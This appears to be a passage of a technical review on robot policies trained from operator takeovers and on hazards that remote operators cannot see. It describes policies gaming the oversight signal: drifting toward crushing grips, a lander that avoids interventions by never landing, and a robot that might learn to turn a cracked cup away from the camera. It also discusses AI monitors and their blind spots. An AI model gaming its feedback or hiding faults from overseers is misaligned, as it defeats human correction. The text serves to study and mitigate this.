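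Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the basic arithmetic for any apparent score and any true score in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, a paper on language-model agents, so it carries over to robots. If the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best one, the evaluation must overrate it by more than it overrates the truly best one, and the difference must be at least as large as the true loss. In the grip example, the true loss is 0.8 − (−5) = 5.8, and the evaluation error of crushing exceeds that of gentle gripping by 5.94. For a robot that learns to avoid takeovers, the apparent score is the negative of the number of takeovers. A team would have to put takeovers and harm on a common scale to measure the inflation, but the wrong ranking does not depend on the scale.

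The training method determines how strongly the wrong ranking affects the policy. Suppose the operator takes over after every drop and never after a firm hold.

- RLIF gives crushing a reward of 0 and gentle gripping an average of −0.1 per grip, so it favors crushing.
- EIL labels all crushing grips as good enough, along with 90% of gentle ones. If Q can rate each grip separately, its penalties push the cost of gentle gripping to exactly the threshold B, while crushing can lie anywhere at or below it. The policy picks the lowest cost, so it has no reason to prefer gentle gripping and may well prefer crushing.
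- HG-DAgger learns only from the operator's corrections after drops, which may themselves be too forceful.

A method that copies behavior the operator didn't interrupt can also drift. Suppose a robot crushes the object in 10% of its grips, and each new policy copies only the grips that ended without a takeover. Drops remove a tenth of the gentle grips in each round but none of the crushing ones, so the crushing share rises to 11% after one round and 24% after ten. Corrections would speed this up or slow it down, depending on how hard the operator grips when demonstrating.

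The guarantee for RLIF does not cover operators who can't see the hazard. Luo and colleagues assume that the operator takes over with high probability, typically 0.95, when the operator's own action would be better than the policy's by a certain margin, and with low probability otherwise. An operator who can't see the force takes over with the low probability even when the true difference is very large.

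The simulations also suggest how much RLIF depends on well-chosen takeovers. When takeovers came at random moments instead of after poor actions, the average score fell from 78 to 35 for a robot hand turning a pen, and from 109 to 91 for a hopping robot. However, random takeovers carry no information about any kind of fault, while a remote operator usually lacks information about only some kinds. None of these experiments hid a hazard from a human teleoperator and checked whether the policy moved toward it over successive rounds, so the drift toward crushing remains a prediction.

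### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

An operator who catches every visible hazard may still leave the robot's task poorly defined. In one of the moon-landing tests by Pronovost and colleagues, the software expert intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues explain this geometrically. They describe a policy by how much of its time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. When policies may choose actions at random, the possible descriptions form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. The expected number of interventions is a linear function on that shape, so the policies with the fewest expected interventions make up one of its faces. That face is a single point if the expert objects to every departure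 from the best action, and avoiding interventions is then enough to learn the task. But if the expert objects to only one bad action, the face is large and includes many useless policies.

The informativeness of an intervention strategy can be measured by the largest difference in true value between two policies on the face. An unseen hazard increases this difference. If crushing never causes a takeover, policies that crush objects can lie on the same face as policies that handle every object safely.

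RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning) subtracts a point for each intervention and adds a smaller penalty, with weight ω, for departing from the robot's earlier policy. When ω is very small, this favors policies with the fewest interventions and, among those, one that acts much like the earlier policy. In the test with the descent rule, RIFT landed successfully. When the expert intervened 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of runs, while RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 1%.

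These results depend on an earlier policy that contains useful information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues gave RIFT a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded about half the time, RIFT hardly improved it. They also prove that no rule for picking one policy from the face is best for every goal. All their experts were programs, and they leave tests with people to future work.

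Some of the software experts responded only to the lander's horizontal behavior. RIFT's failures under those experts were crashes into the ground, which the intervention rule did not cover. These crashes closely resemble failures from a hazard the operator cannot see.

For a robot hand, RIFT could preserve a gentle grip that the robot had learned from good demonstrations, but only if gentle gripping did not cause more takeovers. Suppose the earlier policy grips gently 95% of the time and crushes 5% of the time. If both grips lead to takeovers equally often, RIFT keeps those shares. If the operator takes over in 10% of gentle grips, because of drops, and in no crushing ones, a single-step version of RIFT's formula gives each grip a share proportional to

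earlier share × e^(−takeover rate / ω).

The crushing share rises from 5% to 13% with ω = 0.1 and to 89% with ω = 0.02. A larger ω preserves the original grip better but makes the robot slower to correct faults that the operator can see. The original grip may not be safe either, since the demonstrations often come from the same station, where the operator could not feel the force.

### Whether the policy can sense the hazard

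Lang and colleagues assume that the policy observes the full state of the world. Some robot policies receive information that the operator lacks, such as the contact signals in the coffee-machine task. Others have only the cameras. This difference affects what a policy learns from bad labels and what it could learn from good ones.

A policy without a force sensor can still learn to crush objects, because it controls how far the fingers close and can learn that closing them further prevents drops. But it can't adjust its grip to a difference that doesn't appear in its inputs. If half the cups are light and fragile, half are heavy and sturdy, and all of them look the same, it can't choose a different grip for each kind.

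| Grip force | Fragile cup | Sturdy cup | True average | Average if cracks are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 N | Held safely (+1) | Dropped (−1) | 0 | 0 |
| 12 N | Cracked (−5) | Held safely (+1) | −2 | +1 |

An operator who can't see the cracks and counts every held cup as safe would teach any policy to use 12 N. With correct labels, a policy that has only cameras would switch to 8 N and raise its true average from −2 to 0, though it would still drop every heavy cup. A policy that could also feel the weight could use the right force for each cup and reach +1, but only if the labels reflected the cracks.

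The extra sensor can make matters worse when labels are misleading. A policy that senses force could learn to press just below the level at which a crack becomes visible, which would be much harder with only cameras. Lang and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which a policy learns to hide bad outcomes it did not cause. Similarly, a robot that sensed a cup crack through no fault of its own might learn to turn the cracked side away from the camera.

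## Giving operators the missing information and limiting what silence counts for

A policy can't learn to avoid a hazard from an operator who never had evidence of it. A team can add the missing evidence to the operator's feed, or stop counting silence as approval when the operator lacked that evidence. It can also build a limit into the robot, so that safety doesn't depend on what the operator notices. Most of the people who tested better displays were driving the robots, as in the earlier studies.

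### Added and reconstructed views

When the arm or its load blocks a camera, a second camera elsewhere can help. Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2022), in *A Method For Automated Drone Viewpoints to Support Remote Robot Manipulation*, put one on a drone that follows the robot's gripper. Software picks the drone's position by minimizing a weighted sum of penalties for an off-center gripper, a line of sight blocked by a wall or the robot's arm, and closeness to obstacles. Drones drift, so the team measured the largest drift and made the software treat the drone as larger by that amount. A second search looks for good views from other parts of the workspace, and the operator can switch to one with a toggle.

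A drone camera that stays centered on the gripper suits a driver, who mostly needs to see the gripper. A supervisor also needs to see the robot's elbow and anyone walking up to the table, and the camera may miss both. In a home, the drone would be another moving machine to supervise.

Software can also build new views from cameras the robot already has. In *A Flexible Framework for Virtual Omnidirectional Vision to Improve Operator Situation Awareness*, Oehler and von Stryk (2021) start with an imaginary surface around the robot, such as a plane or a cylinder. For each pixel of the new view, the software finds the matching point on that surface, works out where each real camera would see it, and copies the color from the camera whose image shows it closest to the center. On Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has no camera pointing straight ahead, they combined images from two angled front cameras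 into a forward view and produced a view from above. On another robot, they colored the points measured by a lidar so the operator could look at the scene from any angle.

Earlier research found that operators concentrate on the main camera and often miss changes in the others. A single combined view can reduce this problem, but it is only accurate for objects near the imaginary surface. If two cameras are 10 cm apart and the surface is 2 m away, the software misaligns an object 50 cm away by about 8.6° between the two images, so a hand on the seam can appear twice or partly disappear. A new view also can't include anything that no sensor recorded.

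### The digital-twin interface

A digital twin is a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings that moves as they do. *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, the October 2026 paper whose force arrows and heatmap appeared in the paper-cup test, also used a twin to show operators what an object blocked from view. The team photographed each object from all sides, built a 3D model from the photos and attached a printed marker to the object so that a camera could track it. The operator wore a headset and controlled two robot hands with their own bare hands.

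The interface offered two ways to see behind an object:

- With the movable view, the robot pauses automatically as its hands approach the object. The operator positions a virtual camera, confirms the choice and carries on with the new picture beside the normal view. The operator can't change the viewpoint after confirming it.
- With the see-through view, the operator looks at virtual copies of the hands and the object. As a fingertip approaches, the part of the object in front of it becomes transparent, and red dots mark the nearest points on the object's surface.

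Fourteen people used the interface to lift a box whose hand openings were on the far side. At least three fingers of each hand had to be in the openings, and the box had to stay up for four seconds. Each participant made two attempts under each of six conditions.

| Display | Successes without force arrows | Successes with force arrows | Average retries, without and with arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
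| Normal view | 17 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 1.47 and 0.81 |
| Movable view | 22 of 28 | 20 of 28 | 1.18 and 1.50 |
| See-through view | 22 of 28 | 23 of 28 | 0.59 and 0.70 |

The retries are extra attempts to insert the fingers, counted only in successful trials. Across both force conditions, people succeeded in 59% of trials with the normal view, 75% with the movable view and 80% with the see-through view. The paper presents these results as descriptive, and with only 14 people, the true benefit of the other two views could be much smaller. Force arrows made little difference to success in this task, although they were meant to show which fingers were touching the box.

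The movable view did worse partly because participants often chose viewpoints that didn't show whether the fingers were in, and some found the panel mentally demanding. A supervisor would have more trouble choosing a viewpoint, since the policy decides where the hands go next. The automatic pause could still help by giving the supervisor time to look before contact.

The twin also introduces errors. If the object's position updates 100 ms later than the robot's, a box carried at 0.5 m/s appears 5 cm behind the robot's hands. The twin contains only things that the team scanned and marked in advance, so a child's hand on the box would not appear. The paper leaves the effect of reconstruction errors and delays on operators to future research. Until someone measures that effect, a supervisor should have the live video next to the twin.

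### Predictive displays

A predictive display draws the robot where it should be now, or where it will be when a command arrives, instead of where the delayed video last showed it. *XR Prototyping of Mixed Reality Visualizations* (2024) traces the idea to an early "phantom robot", a virtual copy that operators moved over the video while the real robot followed later. It also cites a system that used a virtual stand-in to handle a three-second delay.

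In *RoboTwin*, Yelchuri, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a version for remote surgery on an ordinary robot arm. The operator drives a twin that runs on a nearby computer and responds almost at once, and a second twin beside the real robot passes on the commands. They report more accurate control and lower workload with the twin. They also conclude that the quality of surgery improved greatly, but they base this on the workload questionnaire, which measures only how hard the work felt.

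The operator in this system also feels forces, but they come from simulated contact. If the real surface is stiffer than the simulated one, the operator feels too little resistance.

Image-recognition software keeps the twin up to date by looking for known tools in the image from a single depth camera. Yelchuri and colleagues note that it can miss a tool when the robot is in the way, or when the tool is at the edge of the scene or too close to the camera. To find unfamiliar objects, they look for differences between the camera image and one rendered from the twin. A supervision station could use the same comparison to warn an operator that the twin is incomplete, but only about things the camera can see.

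For a supervisor, the prediction has to come from the policy's plan, because the supervisor isn't sending any commands. With the delays in the earlier example (200 ms for the picture and 50 ms for commands), the station would draw the robot's arm 250 ms ahead of the video. But the plan doesn't include what people will do. If someone is reaching into the workspace at 1 m/s, their arm is already 20 cm from where the video shows it, so the display shows the robot's predicted position alongside the person's old one.

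Newer systems generate whole video frames to fill this gap. According to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026), researchers have typically built versions for robots in structured environments and have not checked how accurate the predictions are over time under delay in changing scenes. Generated video is also risky for labeling, because an operator has no reason to doubt a smooth, plausible picture.

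### Force by touch, sound and color

Graves, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested contact feedback in *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*. Sixteen pairs of people each controlled two humanoid robots that had to turn over a plastic crate together. A curtain hid the robots, so the operators saw them only on video. Every pair worked with video alone, with added sound, with added vibration and with both, in an order that balanced the effects of practice.

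The robots' fingers had touch-sensitive skin, and the software divided its readings into four levels. When a finger's reading changed level, the operator's glove vibrated on the matching finger or the headset played a note whose pitch identified the finger. All 32 operators ranked vibration above sound, and 18 ranked it as the most effective of the four conditions. Yet the team detected no difference in completion time, failures or workload. The study could reliably detect only large differences in completion time, of about 45%, so it may have missed a useful improvement. The team did find that practice sped up the harder half of the task by 19% from one block of attempts to the next.

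The glove vibrates only when the contact level changes, so a steady crushing grip produces only a short burst, and a supervisor who misses it gets no reminder. The skin measures contact only roughly and isn't calibrated in newtons, so the highest level does not mean that an object is about to break.

A warning tied to the hazard itself may be easier to use. Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, tested two wristbands. One inflated to squeeze the wrist when the simulated gripper had a stable hold, and the other vibrated when an object was about to break or slip. The vibration started at two pulses a second and rose to 20 as the danger grew. The team compared the wristbands with no feedback, a colored overlay on the gripper and pressure on the fingertips. All four conditions gave similar results when people used one arm,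 but with two arms, the wristbands gave better performance and lower workload.

The two-arm task resembles supervision more closely. While people concentrated on picking up a cube with the right gripper, a container could slip out of the left one unnoticed. The wristbands could alert them to a hazard they weren't watching. But the simulator supplied exact contact forces, which real sensors can't do. An earlier experiment in the same paper also tried the inflatable band for warnings, and the band's delay made some arrive just after the cube had broken. Operators would have received those warnings too late for their silence to be meaningful.

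Color can also reduce workload. In the paper-cup test, average workload fell from 65.7 out of 100 without a force display to 45.8 with the heatmap and 39.7 with the arrows. The share of creased cups differed significantly between the displays, but the overall success rate did not. *ViHaTeleop* found a similar pattern with vibration hardware that costs less than $10 per hand. Its nine participants consistently preferred the feedback, but the objective results were mixed. Tasks with several stages may have taken longer because people had to interpret a cue at each contact.

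People's preference for a force display is therefore weak evidence that it works. For supervision, a team needs to know whether the display makes operators take over when force is excessive but not when it is normal, which these studies did not test.

### Previews of planned motion

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a system that shows the supervisor a preview of the policy's planned actions. PHIL draws the planned paths of the gripper's two fingertips in a headset, aligned with the real workspace. The distance between the two lines shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. Each preview covers 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and the system replaces it every half second.

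In the earlier example of the empty and full mugs, the robot's two possible paths separated only half a second before contact. With PHIL's timing, the preview would first show the hand reaching the full mug between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before contact. Stopping the robot took 1.2 seconds in the delay example, so the operator would sometimes have enough time. However, the robot may not follow the preview, because it executes only the first 10 of the 30 actions before it plans again, and the new plan may differ.

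PHIL also changes what the policy learns from a takeover. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps planning from the robot's current position without moving it. The system pairs each rejected plan, A⁻, with what the robot actually did over the same period, A⁺. It then trains the policy with the penalty

−log σ(β(ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺))),

where ℓ measures how poorly the policy reproduces a sequence of actions, σ converts a number into a probability, and β sets how sharply the penalty responds. If β is 1 and the policy reproduces the correction better by one unit, the penalty is 0.31. If it reproduces the rejected plan better by one unit, the penalty is 1.31.

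The team measured the effects of the preview and this training method separately on four real tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each policy learned from five episodes of corrections, then made 25 attempts per task. The table shows totals across the four tasks.

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
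| Copying the corrections | 37 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Preferring corrections to rejected plans | 31 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

With ordinary copying, the preview made almost no difference overall and lowered the success rate on the towel task. With the preference method, it helped on all four tasks. But mixing the two kinds of correction gave the best result for copying and the worst for the preference method, so the benefit depends heavily on the details of training. Among successful robots, those trained on previewed corrections made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements. The team evaluated the trained policies but did not measure how many hazards the operators caught.

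PHIL draws only the gripper's path, so it would not show an elbow about to hit a shelf. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a display that shows a semi-transparent copy of the whole robot in its planned final position, then removes the copy after a delay to avoid clutter. The copy would show where the elbow ends up, but not everything it passes on the way. The type of screen can matter too. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) cites a user study in which people worked faster and more accurately with a headset showing the arm's planned motion than with a flat display.

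### False alarms

An alarm takes less attention than a display the operator has to keep reading, but when hazards are rare, most alarms are false. In the example of 1,000 segments, 50 were unsafe. An alarm that catches 80% of these and goes off in 10% of the acceptable segments produces 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. An operator who finds that seven in ten alarms are false may start ignoring them, which makes a takeover less likely even when an alarm is correct.

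False alarms can also spoil training data, because a method like EIL labels the actions before a takeover as bad, even when a false alarm prompted it. The station should show the evidence for each alarm, such as the grip force and the limit for that object, so that the operator can judge whether to act. It should also record the alarm. Without that record, engineers can't tell whether the operator saw a problem or just obeyed a warning.

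### Recording approval for each hazard separately

Even a good feed will hide some hazards, so a training method should count an operator's silence as approval only of what the operator could judge. None of the methods described so far records this for each hazard. The following rule is therefore a proposal, with no experiments to support it.

1. List the hazards that matter for the task, such as hitting a person, dropping the object, squeezing it too hard and overheating a motor.
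2. For each hazard, name the signal that would reveal it. A view of the space around the arm might reveal a collision, while a force reading might reveal a crushing grip.
3. Check the station's records to see whether that signal reached the operator clearly, and early enough to stop the robot. A camera that the operator hadn't selected doesn't count, and neither does a frozen picture or a late warning.
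4. If the operator stayed silent, record approval for the hazards whose signals passed this check.
5. Mark all the other hazards as unknown.

Suppose a robot places a glass on a shelf while the operator watches sharp, live video from two good angles. The station has no force display, and the operator doesn't intervene.

| Hazard | Signal that would reveal it | Did it reach the operator in time? | Record |
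|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a person | View of the space around the arm | Yes | Approved |
| Glass misses the shelf | Side view of the glass and the shelf | Yes | Approved |
| Fingers squeeze the glass too hard | Grip force | No | Unknown |
| Hand presses the glass into the shelf | Force at the wrist | No | Unknown |
| Shoulder motor overheats | Motor temperature | No | Unknown |

If the video had frozen for the last half second, the first two hazards would also be unknown for that part of the segment.

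A method with a single cost for each action can't store this record, because it can't mark an action as safe in one respect and unknown in another. EIL's penalty for silent steps could become a sum over hazards:

Σ cₕ × max(0, Qₕ − Bₕ).

Here Qₕ is the learned cost of the action for hazard h, Bₕ is the highest acceptable cost, and cₕ is 1 if the operator could have seen that hazard and 0 otherwise. For the glass, silence would lower the estimated cost of collisions and drops but leave the cost of squeezing unchanged.

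Leaving a label blank does not protect the glass, because a policy that chooses actions by their known penalties can still learn to squeeze harder to prevent drops. The team has to get the missing information from another source. If the robot logged a grip of 6 N and tests show that this type of glass can withstand 15 N, software can mark the squeeze as acceptable without asking the operator. If the robot has no force sensor, the team can test the grip separately or limit how far the fingers close.

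In the 1,000-segment example, 23 of the 50 unsafe segments were approved because the operator stayed silent. A perfect version of the rule would withhold approval in the 20 where the display didn't show the hazard, but would still approve the three where the operator had the evidence. About 372 acceptable segments would also have an unknown entry, though they would keep their approvals for other hazards. A team that has measured how often operators respond to each hazard could reduce the remaining errors by giving less weight to silence about hazards that operators often miss.

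A takeover doesn't show which hazard caused it, so the station could prompt the operator to give the reason afterwards with a single button press. If the operator skips the prompt, the team should not assume that the cause was a force the operator couldn't see.

Much of the recording is already practical. Graves and colleagues log which feedback channels are on, when someone switches one off, every cue, the video and the delay. Listing the hazards is harder, and the list will always be incomplete. But a record organized by hazard is easier to correct. If engineers discover a year later that a motor overheats, they can see that none of the operators' earlier silence counted as evidence about overheating.

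PHIL comes close in one respect, because it ties acceptance to something the operator could see. When the operator releases the controls, PHIL treats the last displayed plan as accepted and leaves it out of the rejected examples. But the preview does not show force, and the acceptance does not distinguish between hazards. PHIL also treats every earlier plan displayed during the takeover as rejected, including good ones that appeared while the operator was still deciding whether to let go. Learning from Delayed Interventions records how late an operator was, but not which hazards the display could reveal. The methods that model a person's limited view have a similar aim, but they estimate the person's beliefs instead of using a log of the display.

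### Limits built into the robot

For some hazards, the robot can respond much faster than a remote operator. In the delay example, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travelled about 56 cm before the operator could stop it. If the robot's own sensor triggers the brakes within 0.1 s and braking takes 0.15 s, the hand travels less than 9 cm.

The software on the humanoids that Graves and colleagues used restricted how far the shoulders could move, kept a zone around the head clear, and made an arm yield when its motor current rose too high. The robot held its position if the headset lost track of the operator and paused if the operator took the headset off. *TeleopLab* (2025) describes a simpler limit, a fence that stops the robot arm from advancing past a certain point while students load samples into a testing machine by remote control.

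These limits work whether or not the operator is paying attention, but a fixed limit only approximates what is safe. Motor current, for example, indicates the torque at a joint, not the force at the hand. The torque that held the pan in the earlier example could also produce a push of about 20 N at 60 cm from the shoulder, or 39 N at 30 cm. A limit low enough to protect a person close to the shoulder could stop the robot from holding the pan.

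Force limits also don't account for what the robot is touching, so no single limit suits both the fragile and the sturdy cups in the earlier example. A speed limit makes a collision gentler but does not stop a robot from slowly handing a kettle of boiling water to a child. Distance limits depend on a sensor to detect the person, and that sensor has blind spots too. None of these limits would detect that the robot has picked up the wrong medicine.

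Limits can also interfere with recovery from errors. In the simulated tests in *Body and Soul*, safety rules blocked six attempts to retry a task or hand control back to the policy after an error. A robot that stops for safety while holding something heavy may need a person to help it finish.

If the log shows only the safe result after one of these limits activates, training credits the policy with the limit's correction, as it did with the recovery program's actions, and the policy may learn to push until the limit stops it. Recording each activation as a fault provides a useful training label even when the operator saw nothing. If a limit doesn't activate, that is also informative, but only about the quantity the limit measures.

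### Automated supervisors

An AI model can watch for problems that a fixed limit can't detect, such as a robot going for the wrong object. *Body and Soul* presents RoboHarness-Zero, a system from November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra, a model that interprets images and text, supervises the policy that normally controls the robot. At each check, the model receives two side views and a wrist view, along with the positions of the base, hand and gripper. It can also zoom in or measure the depth at a point in the image. If the robot stops making progress or goes for the wrong object, the model first rewords the instruction. If that fails, it can move the robot itself for a limited time.

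In 200 simulated kitchen scenes, supervision raised the policy's success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. With supervision, the policy succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed on its own, but failed in 11 of the 115 where it had succeeded. Repeating the original instruction at regular intervals, without a model, gave a success rate of 56.5%, so the improvement did not come simply from running the policy again.

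One of the 11 losses was the possible false alarm about the spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. The system triggers a review after six seconds of movement in which the hand gets less than 2 cm closer to its target and the model does not confirm that a step is complete. Stirring keeps the hand in roughly the same place, so it can meet these conditions. The paper does not establish that this caused the mistake.

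Unnecessary interventions cost more when the policy is already good. If the policy succeeds in a share b of scenes and the supervisor rescues a share s of its failures, the supervisor has to preserve at least

1 − s(1 − b)/b

of the successes to avoid making the robot worse overall. With b at 57.5% and s at 43.5%, that is 68%, and the system preserved 90%. If the policy already succeeded 95% of the time, the supervisor would have to preserve about 98%.

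The model is also too slow to prevent a sudden injury. By default, it checks after eight seconds of robot movement, and waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time. A physical robot would have to pause for each answer or continue unsupervised in the meantime.

More frequent checks would not give the model information that the cameras don't capture. RoboHarness-Zero's listed inputs include no force signal, so the model could also miss a crushing grip that looks normal to a person. *AutoIntervene* (2026), another automated monitor, evaluates each moment from the policy's camera images and planned actions. It can detect a plan that doesn't suit the scene, but both the policy and the monitor can miss a hazard that isn't in the images. Monitors that read a policy's internal activity have the same weakness when the policy's inputs contain no evidence of the hazard.

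In the 1,000-segment example, the feed showed 60% of hazards, and the operator caught 54% of all hazards. If a model watching the same feed independently caught 80% of the visible hazards, it and the operator would together catch about 59% of all hazards. Without the model, adding a force sensor and a limit that stop half of the previously hidden hazards would raise the total from 54% to 74%. If the model's silence is used as training data, it needs the same hazard-by-hazard record as the operator's silence.
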